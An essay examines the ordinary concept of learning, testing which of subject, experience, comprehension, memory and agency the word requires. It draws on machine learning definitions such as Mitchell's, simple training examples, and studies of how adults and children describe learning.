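# The ordinary concept of learning: subject, experience, comprehension, memory and agency

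## What the word "learn" covers and how its conditions can be tested

To learn is to acquire knowledge, beliefs, skills or habits. In everyday English a child learns the alphabet, a dog learns to sit, and a commuter learns that the bridge is shut. Since the 1950s engineers have also used the verb for computer programs, and "machine learning" is now the usual name for the methods behind most artificial intelligence. Whether a program learns in the same sense as a child depends partly on facts about the program and partly on what "learn" means, since nobody can check whether a machine meets the conditions for learning without first settling what they are.

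### Folk concepts and scientific definitions

A folk concept is the understanding of a word that guides its everyday use. In a 2010 handbook of anthropology, J. H. Bernstein described it as a notion that has a "popularly understood meaning particular to a sociocultural grouping" but that nobody has formally defined or standardized. Ribbonfarm's blog essay *Folk Concepts* (2017) quotes this description and calls it consistent with most uses of the term across disciplines.

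Scientific definitions, by contrast, are created for a purpose, and the only test is whether they serve it. Botanists count a cucumber as a fruit because it develops from the flower's ovary and holds the seeds, but a greengrocer who shelves it with the vegetables has made no mistake. People can use both the scientific and the ordinary concept as long as they don't treat a result about one as a result about the other.

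The scientific and everyday senses are harder to keep apart with "learn", because scientists borrowed the everyday word and much of its appeal. In *Learning*, the computer scientist Scott (1983) wrote that artificial intelligence researchers could either treat "learning" as a technical term with a stipulated meaning or look for a definition that respects common usage. Scott preferred the second option, arguing that a concept that survives in everyday talk must be of some use, so the many things people call learning probably have something in common. Scott also thought that people who use the word in conversation are unlikely to misunderstand each other.

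The word "learn" may not have a tidy definition. Psychologists once supposed that a concept was a set of conditions that were each necessary and together sufficient, as "unmarried" and "male", among others, might be for "bachelor". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, satisfactory definitions of this kind have been found for only a few concepts. A feature can be central to how people think of something without being necessary for it, and much of the difficulty with learning is telling whether a feature is necessary or only central.

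Shepherd and Justus (2015) argue in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication* that experimental philosophy, which studies people's judgements about cases, provides rigorous methods for identifying what a concept contains. Its contribution to evaluating the concept is less clear, and here they turn to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one suited to some task. On this view, finding out what people mean by "learn" is separate from deciding what engineers or psychologists ought to mean by it, and should be done first.

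### The grammar of the verb

English has several constructions with "learn", and they report different things.

"Learn that" is followed by a whole statement. *Machine Learning*, a set of University of Maryland course notes, gives examples of different ways to learn that something is true. A student learns in class that an alpha particle is the same thing as a helium nucleus. Somebody watches Marge run and learns that she is fast. A bored doodler adds up the first four prime numbers and learns that the sum, 17, equals the doodler's age. The first learner was told, the second looked, and the third worked it out, all without practising anything.

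"Learn how to" and "learn to" are both followed by an activity, but they differ slightly in meaning. A person can learn how to change a tyre from a video and then fail at the roadside, whereas someone who has learned to change a tyre can do it, or could at the time. Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, makes a related distinction between knowing in theory how to play the piano and knowing in practice. Some philosophers take practical knowledge to be an ability and others a disposition, but the prevailing view is that it does not reduce to knowledge of facts.

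"Learn about" is followed by a topic. A pupil who has learned about the French Revolution has picked up some facts about it, but the phrase doesn't specify which ones or how many. "Learn by heart" is narrower. Its object is a particular wording, or a sequence such as a telephone number, and someone has learned it when they can reproduce it. This is the usual phrase for rote learning, which is memorizing something by repetition with little or no understanding of its content.

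Some other languages use one verb for both learning and teaching. Kodelja notes that French *apprendre* can mean either, and Slovenian *učiti* has the same double use. Conclusions drawn from the English verb are therefore primarily about English.

Whether learning requires X can depend on the construction in which "learn" appears. Comprehension might be essential to learning about the French Revolution but irrelevant to learning a number by heart. A dog can learn to sit, but saying that it "learned that sitting earns biscuits" credits it with considerably more.

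### Learning and knowing

Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of education whose *Conditions of Knowledge* (1965) Kodelja discusses, argued that learning that something is so does not always mean coming to know it. Someone who has learned that Q, where Q is any statement, has come to believe that Q. If Q is false, the learner cannot have come to know it, because nobody can know a falsehood. For the learning to yield knowledge, Q has to be true and, on a strict view of knowledge, the learner also needs adequate evidence for it. For example, pupils who learned from a textbook that stress causes stomach ulcers came to believe something false.

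Clark Glymour's "Learning" (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the opposite assumption, defining learning as the acquisition of "some true belief or skill through experience". On this definition, the ulcer pupils learned nothing on that point, because the belief they acquired was false. Ordinary usage seems mixed. "Pupils learned that stress causes ulcers" sounds like a fair report of a lesson, but "I learned that the bank is shut" sounds wrong from someone who knows it is open. The tests below allow a more definite judgement about this disagreement.

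### Five candidate conditions

Talk of learning brings with it a picture of what goes on, and the picture has at least five parts.

The *subject* is the one who learns, and is the same individual before and after. *Lived experience* means that the learner consciously undergoes some episode, such as a lesson or a burnt finger, rather than just receiving an input that has effects. *Comprehension* is a grasp of what was learned, which the learner shows by explaining it, extending it to new cases or seeing why it holds. *Memory* matters because a change that vanished at once would hardly seem to count as learning. The central notion is retention, the lasting of a learned change, and a person may retain a skill without recalling how or when they acquired it. *Agency* is the learner's own part in seeking, attending and trying, and later in using what was learned.

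A child learning to ride a bicycle is a subject who has experience, comprehension, memory and agency. Because all five conditions are present, this familiar case cannot show which of them the word "learn" requires and which only usually accompany learning.

### Two tests

Linguists use denial to find what a sentence presupposes. A presupposition is something people take for granted whether they assert the sentence or deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) contrasts such background information with the main content of what a speaker puts forward. The linguist Potts, in a course handout, uses the example "Sam quit smoking". A listener who replies "No, he didn't" or "I doubt it" disagrees with the speaker but still accepts the presupposition that Sam used to smoke. To challenge that presupposition, a listener has to interrupt with something like "Hey, wait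 a minute, I didn't know that Sam smoked!"

Presuppositions of this kind help show what sort of event a verb describes. Roberts and Simons (2023) argue in *Preconditions and Projection* that listeners can work out the presuppositions of verbs of change, such as "quit", from the verb's detailed meaning and general principles of conversation, and that these presuppositions are not a separate item in the verb's dictionary entry. To quit an activity, for example, someone must already be doing it. "Learn" is also a verb of change. "Ana learned to swim last summer" and "Ana didn't learn to swim last summer" both suggest that Ana could not swim when the summer began.

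The cancellation test shows whether a feature is required or only usual. A speaker adds "but not X" to a claim and checks whether the result makes sense. "It's a bird, but it can't fly" makes sense and is true of penguins, so flight is usual in birds but not required. "It's a bird, but it isn't an animal" contradicts itself, so being an animal is required. The word "but" also signals that the second half goes against expectation. "It's a bird, but it doesn't own a car" contradicts nothing, yet it sounds silly because no one expects a bird to own a car. A sentence that sounds natural with "but" is therefore evidence that the feature is both optional and expected.

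The two tests can give different results for the same feature. "That isn't a bird" does not take for granted that the thing is an animal, since it might be a kite. Being an animal is therefore a requirement for being a bird, but the sentence does not presuppose it. Sam's earlier smoking is both a requirement for quitting and a presupposition, because "Sam didn't quit smoking" normally still takes it for granted, and "Sam quit smoking, but he had never smoked" contradicts itself. The cancellation test has to start from the positive claim because speakers can set a presupposition aside in a denial, as in "Sam didn't quit smoking, because he never smoked."

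Scheffler's dispute with Glymour is a useful test, because truth is not among the five conditions. "The villagers learned that the dam had burst" and "The villagers never learned that the dam had burst" both take it for granted that the dam burst. Adding "but it hadn't" to the first sentence makes it contradictory. So far Glymour is right, and linguists commonly class "learn that" with "know that" as factive, meaning that it presupposes the truth of what follows. But when the subject is schooling, most readers will probably accept "Medical students used to learn that stress causes ulcers, but it doesn't."

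Such sentences can be explained without giving up the requirement of truth. In five experiments on the verb "know", Buckwalter, in *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, asked people to choose paraphrases. In one test, participants read, in outline, that everyone knew stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors proved that bacteria were to blame. They chose between "Everyone thought they knew" and "Everyone really did know". Buckwalter concluded that people do not mean such uses literally but are describing the situation from the point of view of the people in it, which is called protagonist projection. An earlier paper, Allan Hazlett's *The Myth of Factive Verbs* (2010), took the literal reading more seriously. In *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge*, Hazlett recalls that the earlier paper's aims included defending an account on which "S knows p" can be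 true even if p is not. That account explains the usual suggestion that p is true pragmatically, by how people use the sentence.

Buckwalter's paraphrase fits "know" better than it fits "learn". It is natural to say of the old doctors "They thought they knew", but odd to say "They thought they learned it" of the students, who really did attend the lecture, take in the lesson and reproduce it in the examination. "Learn that" probably has both a schoolroom use, close to "receive and accept as a lesson", for which Scheffler was right, and a use for discoveries and news, which requires truth. The case also shows that a sentence can pass the cancellation test because the speaker has slipped into someone else's point of view or into another sense of the verb. A pass therefore counts for most when the construction stays the same and a literal paraphrase is available.

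### How Samuel and Mitchell defined machine learning

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program in the 1950s that played checkers (draughts) and improved with play. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) opens by describing the work as programming a computer to behave in a way that, in human beings or animals, "would be described as involving the process of learning". Samuel compares the program's behaviour with that of creatures people already call learners, and leaves open what goes on inside the program. He declines in the next sentence to discuss the philosophical side.

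In *Machine Learning Explained*, the roboticist Brooks reads that opening as Samuel's justification for using the word, and does not dispute it, though Brooks thinks it may have had unintended consequences. It is unclear how much Samuel meant by the word. In the 1959 paper, Samuel recommends games against human opponents as a convincing demonstration "for those who do not believe that machines can learn", which suggests that Samuel believed they can. But in a 1962 essay, quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021), Samuel puts the verb in quotation marks, writing that a suitably programmed machine would "learn" from its experience.

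Textbooks and websites often credit Samuel with another definition, on which machine learning is the field that "gives computers the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed", but Kodelja points out that the article they cite doesn't contain it. The closest statement in the article's introduction is that programming computers to learn from experience should eventually remove the need for much detailed programming. The popular definition would be of little help here anyway, since it uses the word "learn" to explain what learning machines do.

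In *Machine Learning* (1997), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave a definition without that circle. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. The slides for Seoul National University's *Machine Learning* apply this to a checkers program, where T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won, and E is practice games against itself. Suppose that such a program wins 40 of 100 games against a fixed panel of opponents. It then plays ten thousand games against itself, and after each one it adjusts the numbers it uses to rate positions on the board. When it plays the panel again, it wins 55 of 100 games. P has risen from 40 to 55 per cent at T because of E, so the program has learned. If a programmer had typed in better numbers by hand, the score might have risen just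 as far, but not because of practice, so the formula would not apply.

"Experience" here means data or events that affect the program. The formula does not require anyone to undergo anything. It is a functional definition, which means it defines learning by what changes in response to what, without specifying a mind or mechanism. Several definitions that psychologists use for animals and people are also functional.

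Whether something has improved also depends on the measure. Scott recalls that Samuel's program got worse at beating strong players when it went on learning during games with weak ones. By the functional standard, it was learning with respect to weak opponents but not strong ones during the same games.

Kodelja reports that Mitchell considered the formula broad enough to include most of the tasks that people call learning in everyday language. Mitchell's view could be wrong if the formula covers too much or leaves something out.

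Mitchell's definition is broad. In lecture notes on Mitchell's textbook, Riddle (1998) observes that a database qualifies if its users can update the entries, because its answers to queries improve with the updates. *The New Associationism* (2026) accepts a similar result. It defines learning as any computational process that uses input data to improve performance, and so counts a word processor as learning when it changes the font at the user's request. Few people would say in conversation that their word processor had learned something. Scott raised the same sort of objection to an earlier definition by Herbert Simon, on which learning is any change in a system that lets it do better at a task the second time. Scott put a new blade in a razor and shaved better, but nobody had learned anything. Mitchell's definition excludes the razor because the improvement doesn't come from experience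 of shaving, but it can't exclude the database on the same grounds.

Scott's counterexample is a fact the reader has no use for, that Scott was born on a Tuesday. Anyone who reads the sentence has learned it, yet no performance seems to have improved. A defender of Mitchell can reply that there is always some task, here answering the question "On which day was Scott born?" This reply works, but if every new fact brings its own task, the formula no longer explains why acquiring the fact is learning. It only describes the acquisition as a better score. Mitchell's claim holds up well for "learn to", which people use to mean something close to improving at an activity, but much less well for "learn that". The University of Maryland notes make the same division in computing, where traditional machine learning mostly concerns abilities that grow with repeated trials and leaves out learning a fact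 by being told it, seeing it or working it out.

Mitchell's formula leaves out the new case, which is a feature of current practice. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) formally defines "learning" as choosing, from a set of possible rules, the one that does best on the examples the system has received, in the expectation that it will also do well on a new case. A rule here is anything that assigns an action to every situation. Its average loss over situations is called its risk, and the difficulty is that the examples reveal only part of that risk.

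### Training, weights and use

A machine without electronics can show such a selection at work. Around 1960 Donald Michie, who had no access to a computer, built a noughts-and-crosses player called MENACE out of 304 matchboxes. Brooks explains that each box stood for one position on the board and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. A human operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead without looking and made the move of that colour. After a loss, the operator threw away every bead drawn in that game. After a draw, each bead went back into its box with one extra of the same colour, and after a win with three extra. This made moves that had led to wins more likely and moves that had led to losses less likely. Brooks calls the number of beads of one colour in one box a parameter, and MENACE had 1,087 of them.

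A neural network's responses are determined by stored numbers called weights, as MENACE's were by beads. The London Review of Books (2016) describes an early network, the Perceptron, using the example of credit card fraud. Each piece of information about a purchase gets a weight, which is random at first. In the simplest case, the machine multiplies each piece by its weight, adds up the results and reports fraud if the total reaches a threshold.

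In an invented example, a purchase scores 0.9 for size, 0.1 for the time since the last purchase and 0.8 for distance from the cardholder's home, and the starting weights are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.3. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 0.18 + 0.07 − 0.24, or 0.01. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the machine does not flag the purchase as fraud. Suppose the bank's records show that it was fraudulent. The training procedure then raises each weight in proportion to the score it multiplied, say by half of that score, which makes the weights 0.65, 0.75 and 0.10. The same purchase now totals 0.74, and the machine flags it. This correction may cause the machine to misclassify another purchase, so the procedure runs through thousands of examples many times, until few errors remain.

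Training is the automatic adjustment of a model's weights to improve its score on examples or tasks. Modern networks chain together many weighted sums in layers, with each layer's results feeding the next, and may have billions of weights. No simple rule of thumb could tell which of these weights caused an error, so the training procedure uses calculus to compute whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the first and largest stage of training, a language model, the program behind a chatbot, is trained to predict the next piece of each stretch of text it is given. Later stages adjust the same weights to raise the score of good answers.

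Engineers train models this way because nobody can write down the rules for many tasks. In *Springtime for AI*, published in Scientific American, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains that people cannot turn their intuitive knowledge into a clear sequence of steps for a computer, though examples and practice can often convey it. The trained weights contain no list of instructions that a programmer could read, just as MENACE's boxes contained no written strategy.

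When training ends, engineers normally fix the weights and put the model to use. The weights then change only if someone runs training again. The network uses them to compute answers to users' questions but doesn't alter them, much as if Michie's operator had kept drawing beads but returned each one to its box whatever the result of the game. The text of a conversation still affects the answers while it remains in the model's input. For example, a user who supplies three examples of a made-up code may get a correct fourth. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for this kind of adjustment to examples or facts in the current input, which leaves the weights unchanged.

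## What adults and children say learning is

Samuel and Mitchell defined learning for people describing programs. Researchers in education and child development have asked people with no such purpose what learning means, or told them a story and asked whether someone in it learned. Their results are only indirect evidence about the folk concept, because a person can use a word correctly and still define it badly.

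### Säljö's interviews

The best-known answers come from Sweden, where the educational researcher Roger Säljö interviewed 90 people about learning. Säljö (1979), in *Learning about learning*, gives their ages as 15 to 73 and their schooling as 6 to 17 years, so they were a more mixed group than the "adult students" of many later summaries. Säljö sorted their answers into five conceptions of learning, which Smith, in *What is learning?*, sets out roughly as follows:

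1. Learning is an increase in knowledge, or "knowing a lot".
2. Learning is memorizing, that is, storing information so as to reproduce it.
3. Learning is acquiring facts, skills and methods to keep and use when necessary.
4. Learning is making sense of a subject, by relating its parts to each other and to the real world.
5. Learning is coming to understand reality in a different way.

In 1993 Säljö's colleague Ference Marton and others added a sixth, changing as a person.

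Several of the five candidate conditions appear in these answers, although people were not asked about them. Storing and keeping are retention, making sense and reinterpreting are comprehension, and using a method is one half of agency. The first conception, in which the learner simply ends up knowing more, involves hardly any of this. Smith, drawing on the educationist Paul Ramsden, adds that on the first three conceptions learning may be external to the learner, even something that teachers do to a pupil. The learner's own effort, which is the other half of agency, is then optional.

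Ramsden also treats the list as a hierarchy in which each conception implies the ones below it. That may well be right about students, since someone who thinks of learning as understanding reality can also see it as adding to knowledge. But people with the higher conceptions don't necessarily understand the word "learning" better. Someone who says that learning is memorizing would presumably still understand the remark that a neighbour has learned to see the world differently.

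Van Rossum and Schenk (1984) counted how often the conceptions came up among 69 students who answered an open-ended questionnaire. Marton and Säljö reprint the figures in their chapter of *The Experience of Learning*. Six students described an increase in knowledge, 23 memorizing, 15 acquiring facts for use, 12 finding meaning and 13 understanding reality. So 44 of the 69 students gave definitions of learning that don't include understanding.

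The same students read an argumentative text and described how they had read it. Of the 29 who saw learning as knowing more or memorizing, 25 took what Marton and Säljö call a surface approach, treating the text itself as the thing to be learned. Of the 25 who spoke of meaning or of understanding reality, 23 took a deep approach, using the text to understand what it was about. The students' definitions of learning therefore tended to match how they read.

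### Sorting the transcripts

Researchers in this tradition, known as phenomenography, develop their categories from the transcripts instead of starting with a fixed list. They group passages that seem to mean the same thing, describe each group, and check the descriptions against the transcripts, revising the groups as they go.

When Marton and Säljö sorted 30 students' accounts of reading an article, they could not classify seven as surface or deep. Some transcripts contained too little information, and others showed signs of both. They also acknowledge that their analysis may be circular, because they had looked for differences between the accounts that would match differences in how well the students understood the article. They reply that later investigators assessed ways of reading and understanding separately and found the same relation. These doubts concern ways of reading, but they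 probably also apply to conceptions of learning, which researchers derive from transcripts in much the same way.

Interviews have a further limit as evidence of what "learn" means. An interviewee who answers "memorizing" has reported what came to mind, perhaps while thinking of school, but might still say that somebody who grasped an argument and couldn't repeat a line of it had learned something. To find out, a researcher has to present a case of learning that lacks the feature the interviewee named, as the cancellation test does, rather than ask an open question about what learning means.

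In 1979, Säljö himself emphasized that some of the 90 participants had reflected on what learning is, while others took its nature for granted. People who take it for granted may have little to say about learning and still use the word as well as anyone.

### Other languages and other schools

The language of the interview could also affect the answers. Swedish forms "learn" (*lära sig*) from "teach" (*lära*) and a reflexive pronoun, while Dutch *leren* and French *apprendre* can each mean either. A speaker of such a language who describes learning as taking in what a teacher provides may partly be reporting a fact about the verb. Säljö did not compare languages, so his interviews can't show whether this is the case.

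Comparisons of school systems suggest that the Swedish ladder is least universal in where it places memorizing. Chinese students seemed to put great effort into memorizing and yet understand the material well, which observers called the "Chinese paradox". In *The Experience of Learning*, Marton and Säljö describe interviews that Marton and others held in Hong Kong, where high school students seemed to seek understanding first and then memorize what they had understood. Marton's group therefore distinguished memorizing words from memorizing meaning, which Säljö's second conception had combined. British students revising for their final examinations did something similar, so the pattern is not unique to Hong Kong.

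Students may also get some of their conceptions of learning from school. Fu and Liu (2024), in *A comparative study of learners' conceptions of and approaches to learning English*, report an earlier finding that Taiwanese students tended to see learning as preparation for tests, which the researcher attributed to an examination-centred culture. In their own study, Fu and Liu asked 616 high school students in Beijing and rural Guizhou to rate statements about learning English from 1 to 5. Such ratings are easier to compare across groups than interviews, but students may agree with statements that they would not have offered in their own words.

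### What children say

Small children use the word "learn" before anyone asks them to define it. In *They Danced Around in My Head and I Learned Them*, Sobel, Li and Corriveau (2007) searched home recordings of five American children aged two and a half to six for "learn", "teach" and related words. They excluded lines from Star Wars, uses of "teacher" as a name for a person, and replies to someone who had just used one of the words. That left 91 spontaneous remarks.

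The children talked about what they had learned and where they had got it. One three-year-old mentioned learning bad words from someone called Gabor. Sometimes they explained how learning happens. Abe, not yet four, said that babies hear their parents talk, "and they listen and that's how they learn to talk". Talk about how learning happens became more common between the ages of three and five, but Sobel and colleagues found only three remarks in which a child mentioned anyone trying to learn.

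In *Children's descriptions of playing and learning as related processes*, Letourneau and Sobel (2020) asked 92 children aged five to eight at a museum, "What does learning mean?" Some gave no answer or said that learning is when you learn. Others named a subject, such as reading or maths, and others described a process. The older children were more likely to describe a process. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in an earlier study, where four- and five-year-olds often tied learning to a topic and almost all the eight-year-olds described an active process that changes what a person knows or can do.

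The "process" category was broad, however. It included both "when you practice again and again until you know it", which refers to effort and a result, and "when your teacher tells you something", which refers only to a source. A child who gives the second answer may have no particular view about what changes in the pupil.

Letourneau and Sobel also question the common finding that children see learning as serious, compulsory and run by adults, and play as the opposite. Many earlier researchers had asked children how learning and play differ, or had them label an activity as one or the other. Letourneau and Sobel instead asked children for examples of times when a child was playing and learning at once. Children who defined both learning and play as processes gave more examples. The contrast in earlier studies may come as much from the way the questions were asked as from the children's concept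 of learning.

### Learning as a change in knowledge

It seems obvious to adults that someone who already knows a song doesn't learn it by hearing it again, but three- and four-year-olds don't reliably judge that way. Jeong (2018), in *Young Children's Understanding Of Learning And Its Relation To Their Own Learning*, told 85 American children stories in which a friend or teacher offers knowledge to a character who either already has it or lacks it, then asked whether the character had learned it from that person. When the character already knew, three- and four-year-olds did no better than guessing, while five- and six-year-olds mostly said the character had not learned. When the character didn't already know, every five- and six-year-old said the character had learned.

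Children manage this at different ages. In a similar study in South Korea, Jeong found that four-year-olds already denied that the knowledgeable character had learned. Five-year-olds did too when the teacher in the story did not try to teach, but they were divided when the teacher gave an explicit lesson. A lesson apparently makes it tempting to say that somebody learned, even if they already knew what was taught.

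Young children have the same trouble judging their own learning. Jeong cites an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which four-year-olds who had just learned a fact tended to say they had always known it. Five-year-olds were better at recognizing that the fact was new to them.

A harder case is someone who behaves correctly without the relevant knowledge. Wang and Frye (2021), in *When a Circle Becomes the Letter O*, told 75 children aged four to seven in Hong Kong six stories in Cantonese. In each story, two characters produced the same symbol, for example by drawing a circle. A teacher told one of them what the symbol stood for, but the other never realized what it meant. At the end, the experimenter said who knew the meaning and who still did not, and asked which character had learned. In three stories the children would know the symbol, such as the letter O, and in the other three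 it was unfamiliar, such as a sign from a foreign language.

A child who guessed would average 1.5 out of 3. With familiar symbols, the four-year-olds averaged 1.44, the five-year-olds 1.84 and the oldest group 2.40, though 5 of the 25 children in the oldest group didn't finish. With unfamiliar symbols, the averages hardly rose with age, from 1.84 to 1.92 to 2.05. Wang and Frye suggest that the four-year-olds did worse with familiar symbols because they assumed the ignorant character knew what they themselves knew. That would fit other research on young children, but the four-year-olds' scores on the two kinds of story were close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

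Wang and Frye also tested theory of mind, the understanding that other people have thoughts and knowledge of their own. In one task, children had to say what someone who hadn't looked inside a misleading container would think it held. Children who did better on these tasks also did better with the familiar symbols (a correlation of 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match). This was mostly because older children did better at both. With age held constant, the correlation fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant.

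The older children's choices suggest that someone who has learned to write a letter must both draw the right shape and know what it is, which is a modest form of comprehension. But the children were asked which of two characters had learned. The character who drew the circle may well have learned to draw circles, and a child can pick the better candidate without thinking that the other one learned nothing.

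Wang and Frye score children's judgements against a working definition from the scientific literature, on which learning requires an enduring change in knowledge that results from experience. They treat knowledge change as necessary and sufficient for learning. They didn't give adults the same stories, so the scores can't show whether the ordinary adult concept matches the definition.

### Learning without meaning to

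The second study by Wang and Frye separated learning from the intention to learn. They told 72 children in Chongqing, aged three to seven, four stories in Mandarin. In one story, a character accidentally mixes blue and yellow paint and discovers how to make green. In another, a character overhears a song and tries hard not to learn it but learns it anyway. The characters in the other two stories learn nothing; one didn't intend to learn and the other tried not to. After each story, the experimenter asked whether the character had meant to learn and whether the character had learned.

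Every child whose answers counted said that the characters with the paint and the song had learned. Most also gave the right answer about the characters who had not learned, although some insisted that these had learned too. Average scores for judging the outcome ranged from 3.46 to 3.63 out of 4 across the three age groups.

Judging intention was much harder. The youngest group averaged 1.32 out of 4, the five-year-olds 2.48 and the oldest 2.38. Even the five- and six-year-olds were no better than chance at recognising that the characters with the paint and the song had not meant to learn. Intention scores correlated with theory of mind at 0.36, but this correlation also fell, to 0.16, when Wang and Frye controlled for age. Theory of mind had almost no connection with judgements about whether the characters had learned.

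The children's unanimity is weaker evidence than it first seems that learning doesn't require trying. The story of the song is close to a cancellation test, since the character learned the song while trying not to, but many of the children thought that he did mean to learn it. Only a child who says both "he learned it" and "he didn't mean to" has accepted learning without intention. Wang and Frye also mention that small children may be inclined to say yes, which would produce correct answers about the outcome in exactly these two stories.

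In earlier work on the learner's wishes, Sobel and colleagues told four- and six-year-olds about children in a singing lesson who, for example, wanted to learn the song but paid no attention. Four-year-olds were more likely than six-year-olds to say that such a child had learned the song, and the six-year-olds weighed desire, attention and intention together. Wang and Frye object that these mixed stories have no right answer, since an inattentive child who wants to learn a song might or might not pick it up. The objection is fair if the aim is to score children's accuracy. The answers still show what children expect to lead to learning, but children can expect something to cause learning without it being part of what the word means.

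### Learned or inborn

People also use "learn" to explain where abilities come from, as opposed to being born with them. Wang and Feigenson (2019), in *Is Empiricism Innate?*, asked 1,188 people when a character called Alex would first be able to do various things and "how come" she could. Researchers have found seven of these abilities in young babies, including telling two colours apart, recognizing a face, and expecting a hidden object to go on existing.

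American adults thought these seven abilities emerge, on average, between about one and three years of age. They attributed them to learning in 77 per cent of their explanations, either by Alex's own observation or through teaching. They cited learning in only 3 per cent of their explanations of seeing and hearing, but in all of their explanations of reading. Wang and Feigenson also included Hindu adults in India, because a belief in reincarnation might favour the idea of inborn knowledge. These adults attributed the seven abilities to learning 80 per cent of the time. Among 400 American academics the figure was 64 per cent, and among those who study the mind it was 59 per cent.

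The most striking result, 92 per cent for children, is also the least secure. More than half of the children's first answers did not fit any category, and the experimenter then asked follow-up questions. If a child said that Alex had needed many attempts, the experimenter asked whether she learned it on her own or someone had to teach her. Either answer implies that Alex learned, so a child who thought the ability simply came with growing up had no easy way to say so.

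The adults' answers are more informative about the concept. They were willing to say that a toddler had learned that hidden objects still exist, although few people would expect anyone to remember learning this, to have set out to learn it or to be able to explain it. This suggests that the ordinary concept doesn't require learners to remember learning something or to have tried to learn it, at least when the learner is a small child. However, two of the four examples used to introduce Alex already contained the word "learned".

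Wang and Feigenson asked adults about similar abilities in either humans or animals such as chickens, fish and bees. The adults mentioned learning in 62 per cent of explanations for humans and 31 per cent for animals. How readily people speak of learning evidently depends on the kind of learner, even when the abilities are similar.

### Knowing, remembering and what goes unsaid

If learning often ends in knowledge, people's views of knowledge should help us understand learning. Coane, Cipollini and colleagues asked 402 young American adults to say in their own words what "knowing", "remembering" and "being intelligent" meant to them (*Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, 2023). Two of the researchers then recorded the themes each answer mentioned.

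People defined remembering and knowing quite differently. When defining remembering, 38 per cent mentioned a particular event and 29 per cent mentioned experience. When defining knowing, 2 per cent mentioned an event and 9 per cent experience, while 35 per cent mentioned mastery, meaning depth of ability or expertise. Memory of any kind appeared in 16 per cent of the definitions of knowing. Nearly half of the definitions of being intelligent included knowledge, but almost nobody mentioned intelligence when defining knowing. People apparently don't think of knowledge mainly as remembering how they came by it, which fits the idea that learning can last even if the learner doesn't recall the lesson.

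Only 11 per cent of the definitions of knowing mentioned accuracy or truth, although nobody can know a falsehood. People leave out of a definition what they take for granted, so studies that collect definitions can miss conditions that a concept requires.

Adults mention retention, comprehension and use unprompted. Children mention listening, practising and being told, but seldom trying. Experience comes up mostly as a source of learning, such as a parent's talk or a lesson, and none of the categories that researchers drew from the answers requires the learner to be conscious of anything. Children often say who is learning, but a sentence with "learn" normally needs a subject anyway. The sixth conception, changing as a person, comes closest to the idea of a persisting subject, because someone who has changed in this way is presumably still the same person.

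Researchers asked directly about intention, attention and what the learner knew beforehand. None of their stories had a learner who had forgotten everything by the next morning, so they did not test whether learning requires retention, even though Wang and Frye's working definition includes it. They also did not ask whether something that feels nothing could learn, or whether the individual who knows something afterwards must be the same one who did not know it before. In Jeong's stories and in Wang and Frye's, each character stayed the same individual throughout.

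## Whether learning requires a subject that persists

In the stories that Jeong and Wang and Frye told children, a character lacked some knowledge, and the same character then either gained it or didn't. For a character to learn in these stories, there must be a learner, and the individual who knows afterwards must be the one who was ignorant before. These two requirements are separable, because it may be obvious that something has been learning but quite unclear whether it is still the same thing.

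### Testing the two demands

Officials who report on an accident often say that "lessons were learned" without saying who learned them. But "Lessons were learned, but nobody and nothing learned them" is a contradiction. "Learn" is unlike "rain" in this way, since it can rain without anything that does the raining. Negated sentences add little evidence that learning requires a subject. "Ana didn't learn to swim" presupposes that Ana exists, but this comes from the name rather than the verb, since "Ana didn't sneeze" presupposes it too.

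The requirement that the learner stay the same comes partly from the verb "learn". If we say only that Ana spoke no Italian in May and Ben spoke it in June, we haven't reported any learning, even if Ben has taken over Ana's job. "Ana learned Italian" presupposes that Ana herself, not some predecessor, once didn't know it, just as "Ana learned to swim" presupposes that she once couldn't swim. "Ana learned Italian, but the woman who speaks it now isn't the one who enrolled" is a contradiction if read literally, and makes sense only as an exaggeration about how much Ana has changed.

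The learner has to persist through the change itself but need not survive long afterwards. It makes sense to say, for example, "Ana learned the combination of the safe and died that night."

Neither test establishes what kind of thing a learner has to be, and some philosophers hold that only a whole person or animal can learn.

### Wholes and parts

Aristotle thought it better to say that a man learns with his soul than that his soul learns. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) apply the same principle to the brain. Ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole is a mistake they call the "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). On this view, it is the person who learns, and saying that the brain does is like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly.

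Bennett and Hacker's argument treats knowledge as a complex kind of ability, so an animal that knows something can act in ways that an ignorant one cannot. A small girl who has seen the cat run under the sofa toddles over, looks underneath, and is puzzled if there is no cat. A brain can't toddle, look or be puzzled, so nothing could count as a brain showing what it knows. Bennett and Hacker conclude that nobody has given "the brain knows" a meaning, so it is not even false. They accept that the girl needs the right neural structures to do any of this. Their argument also doesn't depend on minds being non-mechanical, since an aeroplane's flight is entirely mechanical and it is still the whole aeroplane that flies.

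The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that parts of the brain do things strikingly like believing and deciding. He argued that a scientist may therefore usefully describe a part as "sort of" believing, much as a young child sort of believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answered that the child says her father is a doctor and points to his office when asked where the doctor is, but no part of a brain does anything comparable. John Searle objected that a brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person. Bennett and Hacker replied that it is certainly part of the human being.

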